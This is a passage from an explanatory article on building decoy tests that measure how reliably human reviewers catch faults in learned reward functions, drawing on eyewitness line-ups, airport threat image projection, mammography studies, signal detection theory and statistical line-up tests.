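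Filtering out the easy decoys leaves faults that are serious but hard to see, which is what organisers of a decoy test want. But the detection rate then applies only to the errors that passed the filter, and is lower than it would have been with the easy ones included. Organisers who filter their decoys should report how many they discarded and why. They can avoid most of the problem by keeping some easy decoys and reporting the detection rate separately for each level of difficulty.

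Another option is to adjust the size of the alteration after each answer. The next alteration is one step smaller if the reviewer caught the last decoy and one step larger if they missed it. The sizes settle around the point where the reviewer catches half of the decoys. If the size shrinks only after two catches in a row, the sizes settle where the reviewer catches about 71%, because at that rate the chance of catching two in a row is about half.

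Perception experiments can run hundreds of quick trials this way, but studying a reward function takes much longer. The practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty made only four unaided choices each, which is too few for the sizes to settle. It would be more practical to use the first few reviewers' answers to choose the rungs for the next few. The organisers should make and check all the decoys beforehand and fix the rule for moving between them, so that they can't steer the result. They still need to include sound functions, because otherwise a reviewer who marks everything as faulty would go straight to the smallest rung and look like the best reviewer. Since the rule holds the detection rate near 50% or 71% whatever the reviewers' ability, the organisers should report the size of alteration that reviewers catch at that rate.

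## How can a decoy give itself away?

A decoy gives itself away when reviewers can pick it out without judging what it would make the robot do. If one cost map has sharper edges than the others, a panel could reject it for that alone, and the high detection rate wouldn't show how the panel would handle a real fault. Organisers can remove many of these cues by editing and displaying every item in the same way. Even with careful editing, the learned reward may still stand out because all the decoys resemble it. Organisers can check for remaining cues by showing the items to people who can't judge the content and seeing whether they identify the decoys better than chance.

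### Traces of editing and display

These are the likeliest cues, with a possible remedy for each. Nobody appears to have measured how often they occur in reward functions.

| Cue | How it could arise | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | The algorithm learned a weight of 3.87, and an organiser typed in 1.5 | Multiply 3.87 by 0.39 and keep two decimals |
| Unusual scale | The algorithm makes its weights add up to 1, but the edited ones add up to 0.64 | Rescale the weights after editing |
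| Unusual signs | Only the decoys contain negative weights | Include a feature that should have a negative weight |
| Edges and texture | An edited region of a cost map has a hard border and no noise inside it | Blend the border and copy noise from elsewhere on the map |
| File details | Names, dates or file sizes differ | Export everything in one batch under random names |
| Order | The learned reward always comes in the same place | Shuffle the items separately for each reviewer |
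| Plotting range | Each map's colours run from its own lowest cost to its highest, so one extreme cell makes the rest look pale | Use the same range for every map |
| Recordings of behaviour | The agents trained on decoys had less practice | Train every agent from scratch for the same time |

Even a random order can leave a cue if it excludes some positions. In *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, Steblay and Wells (2020) analysed six-person line-ups in which a computer had put the suspect's photo in a random position from second to sixth. Anyone who knew this could ignore the first photo and guess the suspect correctly one time in five instead of one in six.

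Recordings of behaviour need care because many methods train an agent while they are learning the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward functions and trained new agents on them from scratch. On a simulated running robot, more practice made the original agent better but the new agents worse. If the organisers showed the original agent for the learned reward and new agents for the decoys, the decoys' agents could look clumsy whatever the decoys rewarded. Training every agent from scratch avoids this. It may also make the learned reward look worse, but reviewers ought to see that, because being unable to train a new agent is a real weakness in a reward function.

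The texture of a learned reward function can also be both a fault and a cue that distinguishes it from a decoy. In another of McKinney and colleagues' experiments, agents had to stay in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and some of the learned reward functions gave misleadingly high rewards there. A cost map learned by a neural network could similarly have odd patches of low cost where nobody drove. A decoy drawn by hand would lack these patches, but smoothing them out of the learned map would hide a possible fault from the reviewers. A better approach would be to make the decoys by editing the learned map, so that they have the same patches.

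### Planted threats at airports

Airport security has the best evidence on how often planted items look planted. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's belongings. The airport records how many of these weapons its security screeners find. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from their own airport.

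The screeners saw artefacts in 24% of the images, after a correction for how the researchers had sampled them. Typically, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an unnatural angle. In 26%, the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. A decoy reward function could likewise be unrealistic, even without any trace of editing, if no learning algorithm would produce its weights.

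Screeners at this airport found 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more projected threats also do better on a certification test. A decoy test with some cues might also work for comparing reviewers if the cues helped them all about equally, but it would still overstate how many real faults they would catch.

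The screeners found a problem in 65% of images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag, where clutter makes the placement look more natural. Organisers could similarly hide their edits in the busiest parts of a cost map. But if they never altered open ground, reviewers might stop checking it. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend keeping some projected threats in trays for the same reason.

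The wording of the question mattered too. When screeners rated whether an image looked artificial in general, they judged that only 14% did, but they found artefacts in more images when they rated the weapon's position and alignment separately. Someone checking decoys for cues should therefore go through a list like the one above, because they could miss some cues by asking only whether anything looks odd.

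### The most common value

Suppose the organisers leave no traces at all. The delivery robot's learned weights for distance, people and rough ground are 1, 4 and 2, and each decoy changes one of them:

| Item | Distance | People | Rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| S | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Most common value | 1 | 4 | 2 |

P, Q and S are all faulty, because P sends the robot down route A and Q and S send it down route C. But a reviewer who knows nothing about robots or people can still identify R, the learned reward, by taking the most common value in each column, which gives 1, 4 and 2. This works because each decoy keeps two of the three original weights, and adding more decoys of this type would only make the majority clearer. The same method works on cost maps if each decoy changes a different region. Rescaling the items doesn't prevent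 it, because a reviewer can compare the ratios between the weights instead.

A reviewer might benefit from this leak without doing any counting, simply by preferring the item that looks most typical of the group.

The surest remedy is to show each reviewer only one of the four versions, so they have nothing to compare it with. Getting 20 judgements on each version would then take 80 reviewers instead of 20, and they mustn't discuss what they saw. This design also rules out asking reviewers to pick the best item from a line-up.

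Using several unrelated base rewards reduces the number of reviewers needed. With four bases and four versions of each, every reviewer could judge one version of each base. Twenty reviewers would give 80 judgements, or 20 for each type of change. But most projects have only one learned reward, so the organisers would have to learn or invent three more, and the reviewers would have to understand four tasks. The same fault might also be easier to see in some bases than in others.

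If reviewers have to see all four versions together, the organisers can build decoys from other decoys. They could start from P and also cut the weight for rough ground to 1, then make a second change to Q and S in the same way:

| Item | Distance | People | Rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| From P | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| From Q | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| From S | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

Each value now appears exactly twice in its column, and any two items have exactly one weight in common, so a reviewer can't identify the learned reward by counting. All three decoys are still faulty. But each one contains two changes, which may make it easier to catch and leaves the organisers unsure which change the reviewer noticed. Two changes can also cancel out. If the organisers tripled the weights for both distance and people, the robot would go exactly as far out of its way to avoid people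 as before.

Organisers can also edit some of the sound items, so that signs of editing no longer mean that an item is faulty. For example, they could double all the learned weights to get 2, 8 and 4. But a reviewer who saw both versions could notice that the weights had the same ratios, which would make the leak worse, so the two versions should go to different reviewers. Sound variants also take up expert time, and they share any faults of the learned reward.

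If the organisers can find enough base rewards, the best design is probably to show each reviewer only one version of each. Reviewers then can't compare versions, and each decoy can still have a single, clearly defined fault.

### People who can't know the answer

Police line-ups have a similar problem, because a witness may pick the suspect for standing out rather than from memory. In 1973, Doob and Kirshenbaum introduced a test in which "mock witnesses", who did not see the crime, read the real witness's description of the culprit, look at the line-up and guess who the suspect is. In a fair line-up of six, about one mock witness in six should choose the suspect.

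Many real line-ups fail this test. Steblay and Wells drew on five field studies covering 1,548 police line-ups and found that between 33% and 68% were biased towards the suspect, depending on the jurisdiction. In another 20%, the suspect was chosen too rarely. They warn that a good average can hide unfair line-ups, so the organisers of a decoy test should check each set of items separately. A learned reward that naive judges rarely choose also gives reviewers a cue, because they could learn to look for the item that seems least likely.

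A worked example from the University of Texas at El Paso shows that a cue can come from the photo itself. The researchers replaced the suspect's picture with one in which he wasn't squinting at the flash. Mock witnesses then chose the six people in the line-up 34, 7, 3, 20, 33 and 4 times. The suspect, who was fourth, got 19.8% of the choices, close to the 16.7% expected by chance.

But three of the other five people got only 14 choices between them, so they were hardly plausible alternatives. Effective size measures how many real alternatives a line-up offers. Tredoux and Naylor, in *r4lineups*, a software guide, give a version equivalent to

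E′ = 1 / Σ(Oᵢ/N)²

where Oᵢ is the number of people who chose member i and N is the total number of choices. Six equally popular members would give an effective size of 6. The UTEP line-up has an effective size of 3.75.

*Effective Size and Defendant Bias in Eyewitness Identification Lineups* (Malpass, 1981) recommends calculating the chance rate from a line-up's effective size instead of the number of people in it. The same applies to the line-up in the first section, where a learned reward appears among 19 decoys. If naive judges divide their choices equally among the learned reward and three decoys and ignore the other 16, the effective size is 4. An expert who dismissed the same 16 for the same superficial reasons and guessed among the rest would pick the learned reward one time in four, instead of one in 20.

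To adapt the test, the organisers can ask people to say which item a computer learned and which ones somebody altered. This is difficult with the delivery robot because almost anyone knows that a robot should keep away from people. The organisers can avoid the problem by calling the features X, Y and Z, or by removing the legend and place names from a cost map. Everything else should look as it will to the experts. Steblay and Wells found that mock witnesses given a brief description of the culprit could miss bias that showed up with a detailed description, so removing labels might hide a cue that the experts will see.

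The organisers also have to decide whether to warn the judges about cues. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2023) examines a German rule that police must digitally alter the photos of the innocent people in a line-up to protect their identities. The suspect's photo may then be the only one without blurring or double edges. Mock witnesses were more likely to pick the suspect from such line-ups. People acting as eyewitnesses showed the same bias when the researchers told them that one photo might stand out and discouraged them from choosing nobody. The bias disappeared with ordinary instructions.

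Judges who know they are looking for a cue may therefore find one that experts would ignore. But experts in a decoy test usually know that some items are altered, so they are more like the eyewitnesses who were warned. It is safer to warn the naive judges too and to fix any cue they find.

### How many judges?

Suppose each judge has to pick the learned reward from a set of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. If one judge in five spotted a cue that revealed the answer and the rest guessed, the success rate would rise to 40%. The organisers want to be able to detect a cue that has this effect.

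They need a pass mark that guessers would rarely reach and that judges using the cue usually would. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real cue. A standard approximation for the number of judges is

n ≈ [(1.645√(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842√(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.4 − 0.25)]² ≈ 56

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Because the number of correct answers must be a whole number, an exact binomial calculation gives a slightly larger answer, 62 judges. If 22 or more of them are right, the organisers should suspect a cue. Judges who were guessing would get at least 22 right 4.3% of the time, and judges with a 40% success rate would do so 80% of the time. Each judge should make only one choice, because several choices by one person are not independent.

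A panel of 20 would be much less reliable. It would need nine correct answers to keep false alarms below 5%, and it would notice the same cue only 40% of the time. Tredoux (1999), in *Statistical Considerations when Determining Measures of Lineup Size and Lineup Bias*, objects to a guideline of about 20 mock witnesses for this reason. In his example, eight of 21 mock witnesses (38%) choose the suspect from a line-up of six, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 59%. He concludes that the result could be due to chance, although under the exact binomial test he prefers, the probability of at least eight choosing the suspect by guessing is only 1.6%. The line-up is therefore probably biased, but the sample is too small to show whether the bias is slight or severe.

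A result close to chance does not prove that there is no cue. *The Jena Eyewitness Research Stimuli (JERS)* describes a nine-person line-up in which mock witnesses chose one of the perpetrators 13.1% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The researchers saw no sign of bias, but the confidence interval extends to 18.9%. To detect a small cue, such as one that raised success from 25% to 30%, the organisers would need about 480 judges. They should decide beforehand how strong a cue they can tolerate, and report the confidence interval whatever the result.

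### Simple classifiers

A computer can run a similar check on far more items. Language researchers adopted this approach after finding that a popular type of test was easier than it looked. The test gives a program two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. On one widely used dataset, it was right about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. The sentences' writers had left clues, such as using "nobody" or "never" in contradictions. Researchers call this kind of check a partial-input baseline because it hides a part of the question that the program should need.

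A year later, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed that a dataset can pass this check and still contain trivial clues that appear only when a program sees both parts together. The most-common-value leak also appears only when items are seen together. A classifier could find the learned reward by counting values across P, Q, R and S, but could find nothing wrong with any one of them alone. Organisers should therefore test the full sets that reviewers will see, as well as single items.

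To run the check, researchers could produce several hundred sets with the same editing method, remove the feature names and train a classifier on some of the sets. They should then test it on sets made from different base rewards, because a classifier trained and tested on one base could memorise the original. Testing across bases is difficult for a project with only one learned reward, though invented base rewards might be enough to expose faults in the editing method.

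A classifier may identify decoys from a pattern in their faults rather than from traces of editing. If every decoy lowers the second weight, for example, the classifier may learn that a low second weight means a decoy. A reviewer who noticed the pattern could also use it to spot decoys, so the organisers should still vary the faults.

### Cues that only an expert would notice

Neither naive judges nor a classifier can rule out cues that depend on expert knowledge. An engineer might remember the learned cost map from a project meeting. A doctor might know that the hospital's software never prints weights to three decimal places, so a decoy with three decimals would look wrong to the doctor but not to a naive judge. Either expert would identify the decoy without judging whether the reward made sense.

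Some cues may affect experts without their realising it. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that their screeners could report only the artefacts they consciously recognised. Screeners also seldom see a real bomb, so they might not notice if a projected one had the wrong colour. Reviewers of learned rewards may have seen too few sound ones to know what is normal.

The organisers can reduce the risk by asking someone who knows the learning software, but won't be on the panel, to look for decoys among items with the feature names hidden. That person might notice an impossible scale or the wrong number of decimals, but would miss cues that depend on the names. A doctor who sees the label "blood oxygen", for example, might use it to notice that a weight looks artificial or to judge whether the weight is medically sensible. Hiding the label from the doctor would remove the cue but also prevent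 the medical judgement, and the organisers can't tell from a correct answer alone which of the two the doctor did.

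## What should reviewers be asked, and what should they be told?

Reviewers should judge one reward function at a time, say whether they would object to it, and name the worst fault they can find. This is close to an ordinary review, and the named fault helps the organisers tell whether a reviewer judged well, guessed luckily, or relied on a giveaway cue. The organisers should tell reviewers that some functions may be faulty, but not how many. Most of the evidence for this advice comes from research on perception and medical screening, because nobody appears to have compared ways of questioning people about reward functions.

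### Five ways to ask

| What the reviewer does | Chance rate | What the score measures | Like an ordinary review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each item alone | The share of items they would mark anyway | Ability to spot faults, mixed with willingness to object | Yes |
| Chooses the faulty one of two | 50% | Ability to compare | No, there is seldom a second function |
| Picks one item from a set of m | 1/m, or 5% for a set of 20 | Whether one item stands out | No |
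| Marks all the faulty items in a set | The share of the set they mark | As for single items, but with comparison allowed | Only partly |
| Names the fault and where it lies | Close to 0 for an open answer | Whether they have found the actual fault | Yes, if reviewers normally give reasons |

In an ordinary review, the reviewer judges whether a single reward function is good enough. A reviewer choosing between two functions also knows that one is worse and can see where they differ. Even with this information, the practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty chose correctly only 65% of the time. Showing items together can also let reviewers identify the learned reward by looking for the most common values.

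Asking reviewers to mark all the faulty items in a set has a further problem if they know how many are faulty. A reviewer who knows that six of 12 items are decoys, and is sure that the other six are sound, will mark every decoy without finding a fault in any of them.

To compare scores that have different chance rates, test designers often use a correction for guessing:

corrected rate = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

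The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. If they know a share k of the answers and guess the rest with a success rate of g, their observed rate is k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives the corrected rate. The practitioners' 65% becomes 30%, because guessing would have given them 50%. The people asked to identify Ms. Pac-Man's goal from a video scored only 53%, but their corrected rate is 37% because they had four goals to choose from.

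Real reviewers often have partial knowledge. A reviewer who ruled out two of the four goals and guessed between the other two would score 50% on average. Their corrected rate would be 33%, the same as that of a reviewer who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest at random.

### Detections and false alarms

When reviewers judge items one at a time, the chance rate depends on how readily they object. Suppose one reviewer detects 80% of decoys and also flags 30% of sound functions, while another detects 90% and flags 70%. The second reviewer detects more decoys but is worse at telling decoys from sound functions.

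Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate from the readiness to object. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it is. These impressions vary, and those from decoys overlap with those from sound functions. The reviewer objects whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold, called the criterion. In the usual version, both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, and the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity:

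d′ = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 30% becomes −0.524. The reviewer with rates of 80% and 30% has a d′ of 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37. The reviewer with rates of 90% and 70% has a d′ of 1.282 − 0.524, or about 0.76. A reviewer who can't tell decoys from sound functions has a d′ of 0, however often they object.

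The criterion is minus the average of the same two numbers, and a negative value means a tendency to object. It is −0.16 for the reviewer with the higher d′ and −0.90 for the other. If the second reviewer became cautious enough to flag only 30% of sound functions, their detection rate would fall from 90% to 59% under the model.

The correction for guessing, with the false-alarm rate as the chance rate, instead gives the two reviewers almost equal scores of 71% and 67%. It also predicts that the trigger-happy reviewer would still detect 77% of decoys after becoming more cautious. To see which model fits better, organisers can ask reviewers how confident they are in each verdict, then count only the confident objections and see how far detections fall along with false alarms.

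Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, recommend collecting such ratings. They reanalysed an experiment in which 59 people looked for the odd one out among four plots and could answer that they saw no difference. Half the sets had no odd one out, and all the participants were told this. One participant reported a difference in 75% of the sets that had one and 31% of those that didn't, for a d′ of 1.16. Two others had similar sensitivity for three of the four colour schemes, but one of them was much readier to report a difference. Telling people the proportion therefore does not give them all the same criterion.

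Organisers therefore need to include sound functions in the test and should report both rates. Small tests need an adjustment because a perfect score would make d′ infinite. A common rule replaces a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0% with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind. With six decoys and six sound functions, the highest possible d′ is then about 2.8.

Scores from different formats are hard to compare even after a correction for guessing. According to the same model, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.37 would pick the faulty function from a pair 83% of the time, from a set of four 66% of the time, and from a set of 20 only 34% of the time. The corrected rates are 67%, 55% and 30%, although her ability is the same in each case.

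The wording of the question can also shift the criterion. "Is anything wrong with this function?" invites more objections than "Would you stop a robot from using it?" Organisers should define a faulty function, for example as one that would make the robot do something unacceptable on an errand in its normal area. They should also explain the features and mention that doubling all the weights changes nothing.

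### Naming the fault

Reviewers can reach the correct verdict and still miss many faults, as the BMJ experiment showed. Asking them to identify the fault also exposes some giveaway cues, because a reviewer who rejects a cost map for its sharp edges will have trouble explaining what the robot would do wrong.

Reviewers who choose from a list of faults are more likely to be right by chance. For the delivery robot, each of the three weights could be too high or too low, so a reviewer who guessed would be right one time in six. An open question avoids this, but a reviewer could still list every possible complaint unless asked for only the single worst fault.

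The marking scheme has to allow for equivalent descriptions. Suppose a decoy has weights of 1 for distance, 1.5 for people and 2 for rough ground. One reviewer might say the weight for people is too low, and another that the weights for distance and rough ground are too high. Both are right, since only the ratios matter. An answer about behaviour, such as "it will drive past people to avoid a short detour", is easier to mark. The marker should not know which items are decoys.

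Some answers won't match anything the organisers planted. Someone should investigate those about the learned reward before counting them as false alarms. The organisers should also keep correct verdicts given without a reason, because people can notice that something is wrong before they can explain it. Reporting the rates of correct verdicts with and without a reason shows how often this happens.

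### The line-up in statistics

Statisticians already use a test that looks much like a decoy test. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, test whether a pattern that someone sees in a graph is more than chance. One example plots housing costs in American cities against how pleasant the climate is. To make a decoy, they shuffle the housing costs among the cities, which destroys any connection between cost and climate. They make 19 of these "null plots", put the real plot among them at random, and ask a viewer which of the 20 looks most different.

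If the real data had no pattern, the viewer would pick the real plot one time in 20. Picking it therefore gives a p-value of 0.05, which is the probability of such a result by chance. For K viewers, of whom k pick the real plot, Buja and colleagues use the binomial distribution:

p = P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(K, 1/20)

If two of five viewers pick the real plot, p is about 0.023, and if three do, it is about 0.001. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) presented the method to designers of data displays as a protection against seeing patterns in random noise.

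The calculation for several viewers has a flaw if they all see the same 20 plots. Suppose the real data have no pattern, but one plot happens to look so odd that everybody picks it. The chance that this is the real plot is still one in 20. Ten viewers who all picked the real plot would then be no better evidence than one, but the binomial formula would give a p-value of about one in ten trillion.

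Later calculations allow for this. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 viewers picked the real plot. The binomial formula would give a p-value of about 0.001, but the published value is 0.017. *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, by VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, offers a method that allows some null plots to be more eye-catching than others. The package *vinference* distinguishes between showing everyone the same line-up, showing the same real plot with new decoys each time, and changing both. Organisers who ask several experts to pick out the learned reward from among the same 19 decoys need a similar adjustment. New decoys for each expert would help, although the learned reward could still stand out every time for some irrelevant reason.

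Other critics question what the p-value means. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out that viewers compare the real plot with only a few random ones, whereas an ordinary statistical test uses the whole range of results chance could produce. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) notes that the result also depends on the viewer's eyesight and the design of the plot. Long and Kay object that every traditional line-up contains a real plot to find, so it can't measure false alarms. They suggest adding sets in which all the plots come from the same source, and letting viewers answer that they see no difference.

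A second procedure from Buja and colleagues, called the Rorschach, comes closer to measuring false alarms. The viewer looks at null plots and reports any patterns, all of which must be spurious. The viewer shouldn't know whether the real plot is among them, since someone who knew that every plot was random might become complacent. An equivalent for reward functions would be a session with no decoys in which reviewers still thought there might be some.

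The line-up's logic doesn't transfer directly to a decoy test. Statisticians use a line-up to test the real plot, which they place among random plots that they know contain no pattern. If viewers pick the real plot, the statisticians conclude that it contains something the random plots lack. In a decoy test, the organisers already know that the decoys are faulty, and they usually want to learn about the reviewers.

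A p-value would also have a weaker basis in a decoy test. Shuffling guarantees that the real plot is another random draw if there is no pattern, but editing a reward function by hand doesn't provide that guarantee.

One research team did make decoys of the statisticians' kind, by shuffling quality scores among sepsis patients and relearning the reward. A line-up of the original reward and 19 relearned ones would test whether the original reflected anything real in the scores, though an original that passed could still be wrong.

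### When faults are rare

A session in which half the functions are faulty may also make reviewers more suspicious than they would be at work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people become disturbingly inaccurate when targets seldom appear. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

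The most relevant experiment took place in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers remained at only about 1% of all the images. Later, six of the radiologists judged the whole set in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer:

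| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 12% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

Rarity seems mainly to make people more cautious about reporting a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity hardly changed. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

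The mammogram results don't fully fit this explanation. The overall rates give a d′ of about 1.37 in routine work and 1.79 in the laboratory, so the radiologists also seem to have discriminated less well at work. Evans and colleagues had to compare real work with an obvious experiment, so something other than rarity may have contributed to the difference.

For a reward review, a shift in criterion alone could make a large difference. Suppose a reviewer who expects many faults detects 80% of decoys and flags 30% of sound functions. If she expected few faults and flagged only 10% of sound functions, the model predicts that she would detect 53% of decoys. Whether this would happen is uncertain, because most of the experiments involve hundreds of quick searches, and reviewing a reward function is slow. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind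 wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention, which might matter less to someone studying a single function. Nobody knows how common faults are in learned rewards either. If 30 in 100 were faulty, the effect should be much weaker than it is for cancer.

Making decoys rare in the session would take much more reviewing. If only one item in ten were a decoy, collecting 20 judgements of decoys would also require 180 judgements of sound functions. Asking for confidence ratings would take less work. The organisers could look up how often the same people object in ordinary reviews, then use the ratings to estimate the detection rate at a similarly cautious threshold.

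Organisers could also separate finding the weakest point from deciding whether to object. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. The effect of rarity disappeared. It returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question about whether the chosen item really was a target. Reviewers' beliefs about how common faults are may likewise affect their answers to "Which weight worries you most?" less than their final verdicts. If a reviewer names the faulty weight but approves the function, the organisers will know that the fault was visible and that the threshold for objecting was too high.

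### Announced or unannounced?

Reviewers who know that a session contains decoys will probably look harder than usual. Slipping decoys into real reviews avoids this, but reviewers who haven't agreed to it may feel deceived. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists gave written consent beforehand but didn't know which cases had been inserted. The researchers gave these cases fictitious names and kept the readings out of official records. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case during routine work.

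An organisation that reviews reward functions regularly could do the same. Its engineers might agree in January that a few of the functions they review that year will be decoys. A project with a single learned reward can't hide a decoy this way, so it has to announce the test.

Unlike announced decoys, unannounced ones also require the organisers to step in after the reviewer's verdict. Otherwise, somebody might install an approved decoy on a robot, or engineers might spend days trying to repair a rejected one. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was part of the study as soon as they tried to file an abnormal report. With reward functions, the organisers would have to step in after an approval as well, before anyone used the decoy.

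When asking for consent, organisers should tell reviewers who will see their individual scores. According to Becker and colleagues, airport screeners who find too few projected threats must take remedial training. Experts who expect similar consequences may object to everything. Their detection rate would rise, but the organisers would learn little about how they normally work.

The organisers should record reviewers' final answers and ask them whether anything looked artificial or familiar, then tell them which items were decoys and what each would have made the robot do. Anyone who has seen the answers can't judge the same functions again. Buja and colleagues make the same point about analysts who run a line-up on their own data, because an analyst who has seen the real plot once will remember it. An engineer who has already worked with the learned reward should stay off the panel for the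 same reason.

### Feedback during the test

If reviewers learn after each answer whether they were right, they will get better at finding the organisers' decoys, but perhaps not at finding other faults. Becker and colleagues tested something similar with students who searched for a rare T or O among other shapes. The researchers added trials that always contained a target, and circled it after the student answered. When all the added trials contained the same letter, students found that letter more often in the rest of the test, but not the other.

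A reviewer who hears that a decoy gave too little weight to people would check that weight in every later function. The reviewer would then detect more decoys with the same fault, but might find a missing feature as hard to notice as before. Organisers who want to measure reviewers should therefore hold back all feedback until the end. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer was associated with a larger shift towards caution, which is another reason to wait when a test has few decoys.

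Feedback is useful if the aim is to train reviewers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their students hardly ever gave any to begin with. Trainers should use many kinds of fault, then test reviewers on a mix of sound functions and functions with a kind of fault that the training left out. If detections and false alarms rise together, the training may only have made the reviewers more suspicious.

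## What does a detection rate say about faults nobody planted?

A detection rate shows how often reviewers found the organisers' decoys. It is also a minimum for how often they would find real faults, but only if real faults are at least as easy to find as the decoys. Nobody appears to have checked whether they are in reward functions. Software engineers have compared planted and real faults in programs. In one program the two were about equally easy to catch, but in a larger study about one real fault in six had no planted counterpart.

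Detecting 16 out of 20 decoys may not show how often reviewers would catch real faults, because they may have been lucky with these 20 or the decoys may differ from real faults. Statistical methods can estimate how much luck could have affected the result, but they can't correct for differences between decoys and real faults, however many decoys the organisers use.

### How much could be luck?

Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 decoys, or 80%. Their true rate, meaning the share they would find over a very large number of similar decoys, could be lower. Reviewers with a true rate of 60% would find 16 or more of the 20 about 5% of the time, and reviewers with a lower rate would do so even less often. Statisticians therefore call 60% the exact one-sided 95% lower bound. For k decoys found out of n, the bound is the value of p that solves

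P(X ≥ k) = 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(n, p)

If the reviewers find all n decoys, the solution is simply 0.05^(1/n).

| Decoys found | Detection rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 60% |
| 32 of 40 | 80% | 67% |

The calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, which they seldom are if a few reviewers each judge many items. Suppose four reviewers judge five different decoys each. If some reviewers are much better than others, the organisers learn less from five judgements by one person than from five judgements by five people. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If ρ were 0.25, the divisor would be 2, so the 20 judgements would provide about as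 much information as 10 independent ones. Finding 8 of 10 decoys gives a lower bound of 49% on the detection rate. The organisers would have to estimate ρ from the results, and four reviewers are too few for a good estimate.

Judgements of the same decoy are related too. If four reviewers judge the same five decoys and all miss the same one, 16 of their 20 judgements are correct, but they have found only four of the five decoys. Four out of five gives a lower bound of 34%, which is the safer figure for a claim about other decoys of the same kind. If a single engineer judges all 20 decoys, the 60% bound applies only to that engineer, and a colleague might do much better or worse.

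### Why real faults might be easier to find

The best argument for treating the detection rate as a minimum depends on the size of the faults. If reviewers find larger faults more often than smaller ones, and every real fault that matters is at least as large as the decoys, they should find those faults at least as often as they found the decoys.

Suppose the delivery robot's correct weight for people is 4, and its operators can tolerate small errors but consider a weight of 2 or less unacceptable. The organisers make decoys with a weight of exactly 2, and reviewers find 16 of 20. If lower weights are easier to spot, the reviewers should catch any unacceptable weight at least 60% of the time, after allowing for luck. The organisers don't need to know which unacceptable weight a learning algorithm might produce.

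The decoys should be at least this large, because the operators can accept a weight of 3 and reviewers would be right to approve it.

The argument has several conditions. The table gives a likely way for each to fail, and compares the resulting detection rate with the rate for real faults:

| Condition | Example of a failure | The rate for decoys is |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults are of the same kinds as the decoys | The decoys have wrong weights, but the learned reward lacks a feature | Probably too high |
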